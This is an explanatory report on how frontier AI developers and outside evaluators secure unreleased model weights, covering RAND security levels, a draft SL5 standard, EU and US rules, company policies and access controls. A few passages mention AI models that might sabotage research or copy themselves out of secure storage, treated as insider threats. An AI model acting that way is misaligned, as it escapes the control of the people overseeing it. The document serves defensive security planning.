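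The scores are for a single operation, and an attacker who tries repeatedly is more likely to succeed. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, an attacker who made a hundred attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

### The five levels

Each Security Level has a definition, which names the attacker, and a benchmark, which lists the measures the researchers consider the minimum for stopping that attacker. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also needs everything in SL1 and SL2.

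| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds | General standards it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random (OC1) | Encrypted weights, access restrictions and logs, multifactor login, software updates normally within two weeks | Lowest stage of a US government model for "zero trust" networks, which verify users and devices instead of trusting them by location |
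| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, logs that nobody can edit, outside penetration tests | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders (OC3) | Few central copies, software interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, staff screening, two independent layers of defence | SP 800-171 or equivalent; CMMC Level 3 |
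| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups (OC4) | Physically separate storage, secure enclaves, hardware limits on output, no access for third parties, four independent layers | FedRAMP High |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | Complete network isolation or sealed devices, armed guards, nobody alone with the system, eight independent layers | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

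A layer counts as independent if the team believes it would hold even after every other layer failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and if any layer fails, the system fails.

At SL3, RAND asks for the measures in SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and for those in CMMC Level 3, which the Defense Department was still writing in 2024 and has since completed. At SL4, it asks for controls comparable to FedRAMP's high baseline but does not require certification. Each of these is one item in a much longer list, so meeting SP 800-171 in full is not enough for an evaluator to reach SL3.

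The rest of the SL3 list contains the requirements specific to weights. For example, making a full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, and no more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies. NIST's high baseline contains neither rule.

At SL3, the security team should also have at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the workforce, whichever is larger. At SL4, it should have about 100 people. A small evaluator may not have two dozen employees in total, but it could still adopt individual measures, or work on the developer's systems and rely on the developer's security team.

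### A claim about attackers

A Security Level is a claim about which attackers would probably fail to steal the weights, whereas a certificate confirms only that certain controls exist. For example, an auditor can confirm that an evaluator keeps a list of people who may open a weight file and logs every time one of them does. SL3 adds the claim that a criminal group with a tester's stolen laptop would probably still fail to get the weights out. A hired team of attackers could disprove that claim by succeeding, even with every control in place, but their failure would not prove it, because a better team might still succeed.

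RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers its level is meant to stop, and that one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and no body certifies that an organisation has reached a level. When a company says it is at SL3, a partner should therefore ask which measures it has put in place, who has attacked the system, and how far they got.

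Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A strong firewall does not protect weights that somebody can carry out of the building, or a forgotten copy on another server. If a developer with SL4 defences at its own data centre and an evaluator with SL2 defences both hold the weights, an attacker could steal them from the evaluator.

The benchmarks cover five settings: training, research, a company's internal use, public APIs, and customers who run the model on their own premises. They don't cover outside evaluation, and some of the measures would hinder it. At SL3, developers should detect and block attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, along with questions about dangerous subjects, and should suspend accounts after severe attempts at misuse. Evaluators routinely ask such questions. RAND also says there should be no separate API that avoids these limits and the monitoring,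 at least for sufficiently capable models, whereas even AL1, the shallowest level of evaluator access, includes the option to turn off safety filters. A developer could relax the blocking for named testers and keep the logs, but it would have to write that exception itself.

SL4 is stricter and never gives third parties access to the weights or the protected system that holds them. Taken literally, this rules out sending an evaluator a copy. One of RAND's proposals for SL5 is a tamper-proof device that stores the weights, runs and fine-tunes the model, and cannot output the weights. Such a device might let an evaluator have the model on its own premises without being able to copy it. In 2024 RAND's researchers knew of no such device, and even with one, someone could still misuse the model through the device's legitimate interface.

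### How good is the evidence?

One objection is that the levels are untested expert judgement. The researchers asked experts what security measures would be enough and looked for compromises where the answers conflicted. They did not build a system to the SL3 benchmark and have a team attack it as a crime syndicate would.

To limit guesswork, the RAND researchers included an attack vector only if they had evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely, or if several experts described cases that are not public. They also disregarded claims that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack if there were known cases of that class doing so. RAND argues that purely empirical estimates would be worse for assessing the strongest attackers, because most of their operations never become public. Several national security experts told the researchers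 that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew about had never become public.

This supports the list of attacks well, but the benchmarks less well. A real case of bribery shows that bribery works, but not that screening staff every six months would prevent it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about which measures contribute most to security, and about whether a company must cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens.

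RAND publishes these disagreements, expects to correct the benchmarks over time, and offers them as a starting point for security teams to adapt. That is a reasonable answer if people use the levels this way, but it gives less support to a contract or law that treats SL4 as a guarantee against spies. The scores also describe what attackers could do in 2024. If new tools make software flaws easier to find, weaker classes of attacker will become capable of some attacks, and the defences against those attacks will belong at lower levels.

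### The draft standard for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues have started to turn the level into requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force. The task force is a nonprofit founded in March 2025, and its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The people thanked for contributions include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, though this does not mean that they endorse the text.

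The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Some of the preparation, such as constructing buildings and adding security features to new chips, takes years. Version 0.1, published in March 2026 as a preliminary draft, therefore covers only work that must start early.

In their threat model, Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker comparable to an operation of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and using infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades. The draft is mainly for companies close to automating their own AI research, because other states would then have strong reasons to steal their models or sabotage their work. It therefore aims to protect the weights as well as research and software, the models' inputs and outputs,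 and the reliability of the systems. It treats models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a kind of insider threat, but has no measures specifically for them yet.

The draft is a partial overlay on SP 800-53. It reproduces the wording of about 40 controls and enhancements from ten of the catalogue's 20 families, adds guidance, and fills in some of the blanks the catalogue leaves. For example, AC-4(9) requires human review of certain information flows. The draft specifies data that an automated scanner has quarantined, and requires the review when the scanner flags something as malicious or gives an inconclusive result.

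For AC-3(2), the draft lets the organisation choose which actions need two people's approval, but says the list should emphasise operations on protected models and their encryption keys. If an operation involves weights, at least one of the two people must be a specially vetted custodian. An evaluator that required a second approval only for deleting backups would not be following this guidance.

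A company could meet all of version 0.1 and still be far from SL5, because most of the necessary controls are in other documents. Thiergart and colleagues plan to base the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold information classified up to Secret. Those requirements include FedRAMP's high baseline and the government's rules for national security systems. The comparison between Impact Level 6 and SL5 has yet to be written. Impact Level 6 alone would fall short, because RAND's benchmark for SL5 calls for protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information. The draft takes its rules for buildings from the standards for compartmented information.

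Anyone working on the protected network must be in a "Red Zone", a space built to a suitable subset of the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies keep compartmented secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Wireless devices are banned, and windows are allowed only where a safety code requires them. People enter through a vestibule with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind them. Within the network, the weights are kept in "weight enclaves", isolated zones with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.

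Government officials accredit an intelligence agency's rooms, but under the draft the company's own chief security officer or site security manager does the accrediting. The draft lists as an open question whether this self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Self-certification would have the same weakness if an evaluator built a Red Zone to receive a model, because the developer would be relying on the evaluator's own word.

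**Staff.** The company assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a private version of the US government's background form for security clearances, and the company also interviews candidates for the top two levels and their referees. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. The completed forms would need strong protection, since intruders stole completed copies of the government version from the Office of Personnel Management.

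Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff one level below, must be escorted continuously, and the company logs their activity. The draft has no category for outside evaluators, so a visiting team would presumably need escorts or full vetting. Full vetting could be awkward because staff at the third level and above must accept limits on secondary employment, and those at the fifth must also accept restrictions after they leave. An evaluator's employees already work for another organization, and their next assignment may be at a rival developer.

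The draft also requires the developer to hold all outside data, explicitly including evaluation data, in a separate staging area and screen it for content that could corrupt or manipulate a model, explicitly including attempts to defeat its safeguards. An evaluator's test set may consist almost entirely of such attempts. If so, the scanner would quarantine it, and one of the developer's staff might then read the secret questions. The two sides would have to agree on another reviewer or an exemption before the test.

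Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against this nation-state attacker, since companies cannot investigate people as governments can. They also report that current methods for detecting manipulative data do not stop sophisticated adversaries, and that a solution may require research breakthroughs. They are uncertain whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand the attacker, whether suitable AI chips will arrive in time, and how companies should screen foreign staff or monitor employees in U.S. states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

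### Secrets that people can remember

A person can learn how a company builds its models without opening a weight file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended RAND's framework to this knowledge. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems noticeably better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data, an improvement made after the main training, or a trick for running a finished model faster.

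Such knowledge is valuable because a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weight file provides one working model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved, about every eight months, the computing power that language models needed to reach a given performance. The thief still needs the computers, data and engineers to use a stolen method, or a buyer who has them.

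Insights are also harder to confine than weights. A frontier model is so large that moving a copy takes time and may set off an alarm. An insight may fit into a few lines of code and can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. It may exist in source code, documents, chat messages and several people's memories at once, so the company has to protect all of them.

The framework covers 44 attack vectors and has five insight security levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. It draws on a targeted literature review, a workshop in May 2025, follow-up interviews and ratings from 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time. The experts considered human and organisational weaknesses highly feasible for every class of attacker to exploit, even amateurs, because listening to an employee who says too much at a conference takes no special skill.

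The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know the whole of an important method. The first two levels are largely ordinary good practice. The third adds formal classification of information, separate network segments and a programme against insider threats. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the fourth and fifth to include isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on remote work, travel and communication, some of which may be impossible without government help. A company can choose different levels for different assets, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights, if it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights.

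This matters most for evaluators who work inside a developer. An embedded assessor who reads source code or talks to staff can remember a training method even if the weights stay on OpenAI's servers. Anthropic used compartmentalisation when it withheld its model's architecture from METR's embedded staff.

### How far developers have got

Public estimates of developers' current security are vague. In 2024, RAND did not rate any named company. Many of its experts understood that organisations, including some outside AI, had already implemented many of the measures, especially at the lower levels. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels for insights, and could probably begin work on the third level now.

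These estimates come from two groups of researchers who spoke to people in the industry, including security staff at the developers. Such staff know their own systems well but have reasons not to disclose weaknesses, and neither group of researchers audited a company. The evidence supports only a rough conclusion that developers probably have much of SL1 and SL2 in place and an unknown share of SL3 and SL4, but have not reached SL5.

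The highest security levels are better supported than the rest because they depend partly on equipment that outsiders can examine. Thiergart and colleagues found in March 2026 that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors still depended on the host computer's processor, and that commercial chips were not designed to resist physical attack. Their draft for SL5 requires AI chips that can isolate their memory without relying on the host and can resist physical attack. RAND calls for physically protected secure enclaves at SL4 and above, but only once they are available, so a developer could claim SL4 without them. An evaluator told that a developer meets SL4 should ask whether it has the enclaves or is relying on that exception.

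## What laws, codes and company policies require

RAND's Security Levels bind a company only if a law, a contract or its own policy requires them. The European Union has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act applies to providers, the companies that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the EU market. Providers have extra duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that the most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires providers of such models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate".

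The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly explains what that word means. Independent experts wrote the Code, and signing it is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta declined in 2025, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way. The security rules are in one chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces with a statement from the experts who led the drafting. Those experts assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would come under the rules for systemic risk.

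### The security goal

Each signatory to the Code must write down a Security Goal stating which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, "non-state external threats", and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and near-future capabilities. A non-state external threat is an operation comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million and major hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the target.

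That description closely matches RAND's OC3, the class of attacker that SL3 is meant to stop. A signatory with the minimum goal would therefore plan for a criminal syndicate rather than a foreign intelligence service. A company that makes a leading model would struggle to argue that it expects no states to be interested, but the Code leaves that judgement to the company.

The Code defines insider threats more broadly than most security policies do. Its definition covers employees and industrial spies, AI models that copy themselves out of secure storage, and accidental leaks. Signatories therefore have to plan for all three sources of harm that Hurel and colleagues describe.

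Signatories report the goal and their measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They must explain how far the measures match international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's report on model weights, which the Code cites as an example. This report is due when the model goes on the market. Signatories must protect the weights throughout development, but the AI Office may not see the full details of their measures until outside evaluators have finished their pre-release tests.

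### Measures for unreleased weights

The Code pairs each security objective with at least one measure. The table lists the main ones for unreleased weights and the likely consequence of each if an evaluator holds a copy.

| Objective | Listed measure | Consequence for an evaluator with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that store the weights | The developer needs to know about every machine and backup that holds the model |
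| Prevent copying to unmanaged devices | Access controls on storage devices, with alerts | Somebody has to receive the alerts from the evaluator's machines |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys in a dedicated security chip | The two sides must agree who controls the keys |
| Protect weights in use | Decryption only into temporary memory; secure enclaves with remote attestation "as appropriate" | Test software must not save decrypted weights to a disk |
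| Limit access | Approval for each person and program, multifactor login, and a review at least every six months | A short evaluation may end before the first review |
| Make theft through an interface harder | Security review of the software, and methods such as limits on output | Tests that need large outputs may need a higher limit |
| Keep out hostile insiders | Background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change the weights | The evaluator's staff may need checks too |

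These measures are more specific than Article 55 but looser than RAND's benchmark for SL3. The Code requires signatories to limit the number of people with direct access, but it sets no maximum and does not require a second person to approve a copy.

A signatory can also replace a listed measure with one that achieves the same objective, which makes sense because hardware changes quickly. For example, a company whose AI chips lack a suitable secure enclave could keep the model on an isolated network and explain the choice to the AI Office. The Code does not give the evaluator a right to see that explanation.

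The developer's obligations under the Code end when it publishes the weights or securely deletes them. They also do not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. An evaluator that keeps an old checkpoint could therefore still be bound by its own contract to protect it fully after the developer's obligations have lapsed.

### Access for outside evaluators

Signatories to the Code must have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, "appropriate internal and external information security protocols", and an agreement to protect any confidential business information it receives. The Code does not specify which protocols are appropriate or mention a certificate that would show an evaluator has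 them.

Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information, time and computing power. Depending on the test, access may include activations, gradients and a helpful-only version of the model. Signatories must also consider the risks of deeper access and take "appropriate security measures". The rule on background checks still applies, so a company can refuse to let an evaluator's employee read the weights until it has vetted them.

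For tests after release, the Code lists several ways a company can provide access: through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. The list does not include sending a private copy of the model to an evaluator's own computers, although hardware supplied by the company could serve a similar purpose.

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, "whether through best practices, the state of the art, or other more innovative processes". Charnock and colleagues interpret access level AL1 as best practice, AL2 as the state of the art, and AL3 as a more innovative process. They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 for a step change or a case where the decision to release depends on the results.

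The mapping gives evaluators and developers a shared vocabulary, but it is the researchers' interpretation and does not bind the AI Office. It also shows a weakness in the glossary's definition of best practice, which is whatever providers of these models accept as the best method at the time. If every provider offers only black-box access, that can become best practice.

Another part of the Code supports a stricter reading. It requires evaluations to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and it lists fine-tuning as one technique. If those people could realistically fine-tune the model, an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot match them. The developer would then need to let the evaluator fine-tune the model or do it on the evaluator's behalf.

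The European Commission's AI Office has begun work on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the subject, planned for July. The office has since published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

### What the Commission can enforce

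Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. The AI Office can now request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fines for inadequate security can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. In extreme cases the Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

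The AI Office soon used its power to request information, sending its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

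Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the European Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model and how they protect their physical infrastructure. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators. Virkkunen did not name the companies, but cash.ch identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the questions.

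Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine the company if it still does not answer, according to Euractiv. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies. Arab 48 noted that the requests do not in themselves establish an infringement. Until the Commission publishes a decision, companies have no official example of security that falls short of "adequate".

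The Commission may also become an evaluator. Under an implementing regulation on EUR-Lex, it can demand access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It must specify which components it needs and the conditions of access. The Commission is building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These environments will hold the same kinds of secrets as a private evaluator's platform, for several competing developers at once.

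### American laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires every "large frontier developer" to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, its practices to "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

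This wording covers a dishonest employee, a hacker and an evaluator who takes a copy without permission. But it sets no minimum level of protection, so a developer could comply by accurately describing modest security and maintaining it. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

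SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law's definition covers theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose unreleased model leaked from an evaluator's server might therefore have nothing to report under that definition unless the leak led to such harm.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers much the same companies as California's law. The bill legislators passed in 2025 called for protection against unauthorised access "including by sophisticated actors", which would have made it hard for developers to ignore government-backed hackers. Later amendments brought the act close to California's approach, in which large developers must publish a framework and follow it. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, less time than California does,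 and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 orders the Defense Department to develop a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for the AI it acquires, including protection against model theft. The department must then include these requirements in its contracts, which would make them binding on AI suppliers. An evaluator that hosts a model for the department could come under the same terms, but one that works only for OpenAI would not.

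### What companies promise

SB 53 gives legal weight to documents that companies first wrote voluntarily. The table compares the security promises in four developers' policies and names the version of each. Companies can revise these policies, so a contract that relies on one should name the version.

| Company and document | Trigger | Promised protection | Named standard or attacker | Evaluators' systems |
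|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 standard (2025) and Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (2026) | For ASL-3, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Strong protection against most attempts to steal weights; further improvements as goals in a public roadmap | Criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that target Anthropic specifically | The 2025 text covers models placed in a partner's environment |
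| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | Security controls that meet OpenAI's "High" standard, including least privilege and outside audits | No fixed class of attacker | No separate standard |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (2025) | Set levels of dangerous ability in several fields | Security that rises with the ability | RAND levels, from SL2 for help with weapons to SL4 for automating AI research | No separate standard |
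| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | "High" or "critical" risk in cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons | Access for a small group, with protection against hacking and theft | None | No separate standard |

Google DeepMind's policy is the easiest for an outsider to compare with a published benchmark because it refers to RAND's security levels. Anthropic is more explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. Meta promises to protect a critical model only as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable, so an outsider would need to know Meta's costs to judge whether it had kept this promise.

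In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. The median for risk treatment, the category that includes protection against model theft, was 21 per cent.

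The scores cover more than security, from risk forecasts to the role of the board. They are based on companies' written policies rather than their practices, so a company with excellent security and a brief policy could score badly. The researchers also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that low marks may be natural in such a young field.

Their findings on wording are more useful to an evaluator. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, and promise to develop protections later instead of specifying them. Some companies weakened their commitments between versions without clearly explaining why. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

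Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, is built around roadmaps and regular risk reports. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a competitor, it no longer promises to pause development when its safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic can argue that a pause by one company would achieve little if less careful rivals carried on. But the change makes the company's future security harder for a partner to predict, because it now depends partly on what other developers do.

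The law now makes such changes more visible. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. The EU Code requires signatories to log changes and send the log to the AI Office. But SB 53 also penalises companies for breaking their own promises, which gives their lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

### How duties reach an evaluator

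Almost all of these rules bind the developer. Article 55 of the AI Act applies to providers, the California and New York laws apply to large developers, and a company's policy binds only that company. They don't cover a private evaluator that tests models without training them or putting them on the market. The Code addresses evaluators' security indirectly, by requiring developers to choose evaluators with suitable security protocols.

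The developer therefore has to pass its duties on. The UK government's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* explicitly requires a developer to check any external provider's security before working with it, and recommends that the developer ensure the provider follows the code. Charnock and colleagues list the usual legal tools: non-disclosure agreements, engagement letters and agreed rules for the test.

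Suppose a developer that has signed the EU Code lends a checkpoint to a private evaluator in London. The developer must keep a register of every copy, so the contract requires the evaluator to report each machine and backup that holds one. The Code's background checks cover contractors, so the evaluator supplies the names of the staff who will have access. The developer must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning of a serious security breach, such as a theft of weights, so the contract might give the evaluator 24 hours to report a suspected theft to the developer.

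If an evaluator leaves an unencrypted copy of a model's weights on a server and somebody steals it, the AI Office can investigate the developer but has no similar power over the evaluator under Article 55. The developer can sue the evaluator for breach of contract, but that may not help much, because a small nonprofit could not pay for the loss of a frontier model and no payment would retrieve the weights. The developer therefore has good reason to check the evaluator's security before sharing the weights.

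Some duties apply directly to evaluators. Government institutes must follow their governments' security rules. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who help apply the Act to keep what they learn confidential. It also requires the authorities to protect that information with adequate cybersecurity. This matters for the Commission's planned test environments and for the experts it appoints. Trade secret law can also apply to an evaluator who leaks a training method, even without a contract. But in the EU and the United States, this law protects only information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, which gives developers another reason to insist on a written agreement.

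Contracts can be more precise than any of these laws, but they can also require very little. A developer eager for a quick test may accept weak security, and an evaluator that depends on access may accept strict limits on what it can examine or publish. Once a model is released, a signatory to the Code normally cannot delay an evaluator's publication for more than 30 business days. The Code sets no comparable limit for tests before release, when the secrets are usually most sensitive.

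## Controlling who can reach an unreleased model

A contract can specify who may test an unreleased model and for how long, but the developer needs accounts, permissions and expiry dates to enforce those terms. In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an outside evaluator to find out whether its next model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Three of the evaluator's staff will test the model for three weeks through an API, so the weights stay on the developer's servers. Their AL2 access lets them query the model, fine-tune it and see how its safety filters react.

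Three weeks is only 15 business days, five fewer than Charnock and colleagues include in AL2. They expect evaluators with so little time to find mainly obvious weaknesses, because designing new tests or repeating failed ones takes longer. Slow security procedures would reduce the testing time further. A tester who waits four days for a login key loses more than a quarter of it, so the developer should finish the first three steps below before testing begins.

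| Step | SP 800-53 | ISO/IEC 27001 annex | Setting in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen the staff | PS-3, PS-7 | 6.1 | Only three approved names can receive accounts |
| Sign the agreements | PS-6, PS-7 | 5.20, 6.6 | No account without a signed agreement on file |
| Issue accounts | AC-2, IA-2, IA-5 | 5.16, 5.17, 8.5 | One account and one hardware key per tester |
| Limit the endpoint | AC-3, AC-6 | 5.15, 8.3 | Two versions of the model, no downloads, a fixed number of queries |
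| Log the sessions | AU-2, AU-3, AU-6, AU-9, AU-14 | 8.15, 8.16 | Full text of every request, in a log that testers cannot edit |
| End access automatically | AC-2(2), AC-2(3) | 5.18 | Accounts close at 18:00 on the third Friday |
| Remove what remains | AC-2, PS-4 | 5.11, 5.18 | Checklist covering keys, folders and chat channels |
| Destroy the data | MP-6 | 8.10 | Deletion 60 days after the final report |

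### Before the first query

PS-3, which FedRAMP's *Personnel Security (PS)* reproduces, requires an organisation to screen people before giving them access, but does not specify what to check. PS-7 extends this duty to outsiders, so the developer writes the rules for the evaluator's staff and monitors whether the evaluator follows them. Here the developer asks for proof of identity, an employment history and a list of any work for rival developers in the past year.

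PS-3(3), an enhancement for information that needs special protection, only partly suits an unreleased model. It requires access authorisations "demonstrated by assigned official government duties", which a private evaluator's staff do not have. The developer could use only the other half, which lets it add its own screening criteria.

PS-6 requires each person to sign an access agreement before getting access, and again whenever the agreement changes, so the evaluator's signature on the main contract is not enough. PS-6(3) requires people to acknowledge duties that continue after they leave their job. None of FedRAMP's baselines includes PS-6(3), but the developer should add it here because a tester's next employer may be a competitor.

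PS-7 also requires the evaluator to report when somebody with credentials leaves or changes jobs, within a period the developer sets. One FedRAMP baseline set this period at 24 hours, according to Cloudaware's *PS-7 External Personnel Security (L)(M)(H)*, though FedRAMP's current page gives no value. A developer that gave the evaluator the 30 days it normally allows suppliers would learn of a tester's departure after the test had ended.

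Tlaie and Farrell recommend non-disclosure clauses with clear penalties and timelines, and staff training that includes simulated breaches and covers whom to contact about a suspected leak. They add that legal safeguards should not weaken whistleblower protections. If a tester believes the developer is hiding a dangerous result, the non-disclosure agreement should not stop that person from telling a regulator.

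### During the test

IA-2 requires the system to identify each user individually, which rules out a shared team login. A hardware key is a small device that the tester plugs in or taps when logging in. It responds only to the genuine site, so an attacker who lures a tester to a fake login page still can't log in to the real one.

SP 800-53 does not clearly require such a key for outside testers. Two enhancements of IA-2 require multifactor login for an organisation's own users, who can include contractors and guest researchers. IA-8 covers everyone else and requires only that the system identify and authenticate them. A developer that treated testers as outsiders could let them in with only a password and still satisfy IA-8, so its security plan should place them under IA-2.

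Most of the queries will come from scripts, which cannot tap a physical security key, so each morning a tester logs in with the key and receives a token. The scripts can use this token for eight hours, and only from the evaluator's network. A thief who copied the token would also need access to that network, and could use the token only until it expired. If the evaluator instead wrote a permanent credential into its test code, one careless upload of that code could expose the model until somebody noticed. Overnight runs need a longer-lasting token or a separate account for the test server, and the developer should approve each one.

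AC-3 and AC-6 govern what the testers can do after logging in. Hurel and colleagues recommend an endpoint tailored to the agreed evaluation task. In this example, the endpoint offers the version the developer plans to release and a helpful-only version. It accepts fine-tuning jobs but cannot export the results. Only one of the three testers needs permission to fine-tune. Only the testers can use the fine-tuned copy, so a mistake in their training data cannot affect the model the public will use.

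A record that a tester sent a query at 10:14, without the text of the query, would satisfy the basic logging controls. A reviewer could not tell from such a log whether the tester was running a biology test or using the model to plan a cyberattack. AU-14 covers recording the content of a session, but none of NIST's baselines include it. Recording everything also puts the evaluator's secret questions in the log, so the two sides need to agree who may read it. They also need to agree how often someone will review it, since AU-6 lets the organisation choose the interval. On a weekly schedule, this test would be reviewed only three times.

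### After the test

Charnock and colleagues cite automatically disabled temporary accounts for auditors as an established way to limit access. AC-2(2) provides for such accounts, and the organisation sets the time limit. The developer should set the expiry date when it creates the account and require a new approval for any extension. Disabling an account does not necessarily end an open session or cancel a token, so sessions and tokens need to expire at the same time as the account.

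PS-4 lists useful steps for removing access: revoke credentials, retrieve equipment and hold an exit interview. But it applies when a person's employment ends, and the testers will still have their jobs when the test finishes. A developer that relied on its usual procedure for departing staff could miss them. AC-2 covers them by requiring that account managers be notified when somebody no longer needs an account. Testers also tend to keep access to shared folders, chat channels and document rooms, which is why Hurel and colleagues recommend termination checklists and searches for dormant evaluation accounts. The testers may need their transcripts for another month to write the report, so access to the documents can expire later than access to the model.

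MP-6, in the SP 800-53 family on storage media, requires an organisation to wipe media before discarding them, reusing them or releasing them from its control. The end of a contract does not by itself trigger this requirement, and the four families on access, identity, logging and personnel do not cover destroying data, so the contract has to set a date for deletion. In this example, the developer deletes the fine-tuned model and the evaluator's training examples, and the evaluator deletes its transcripts, including backups.

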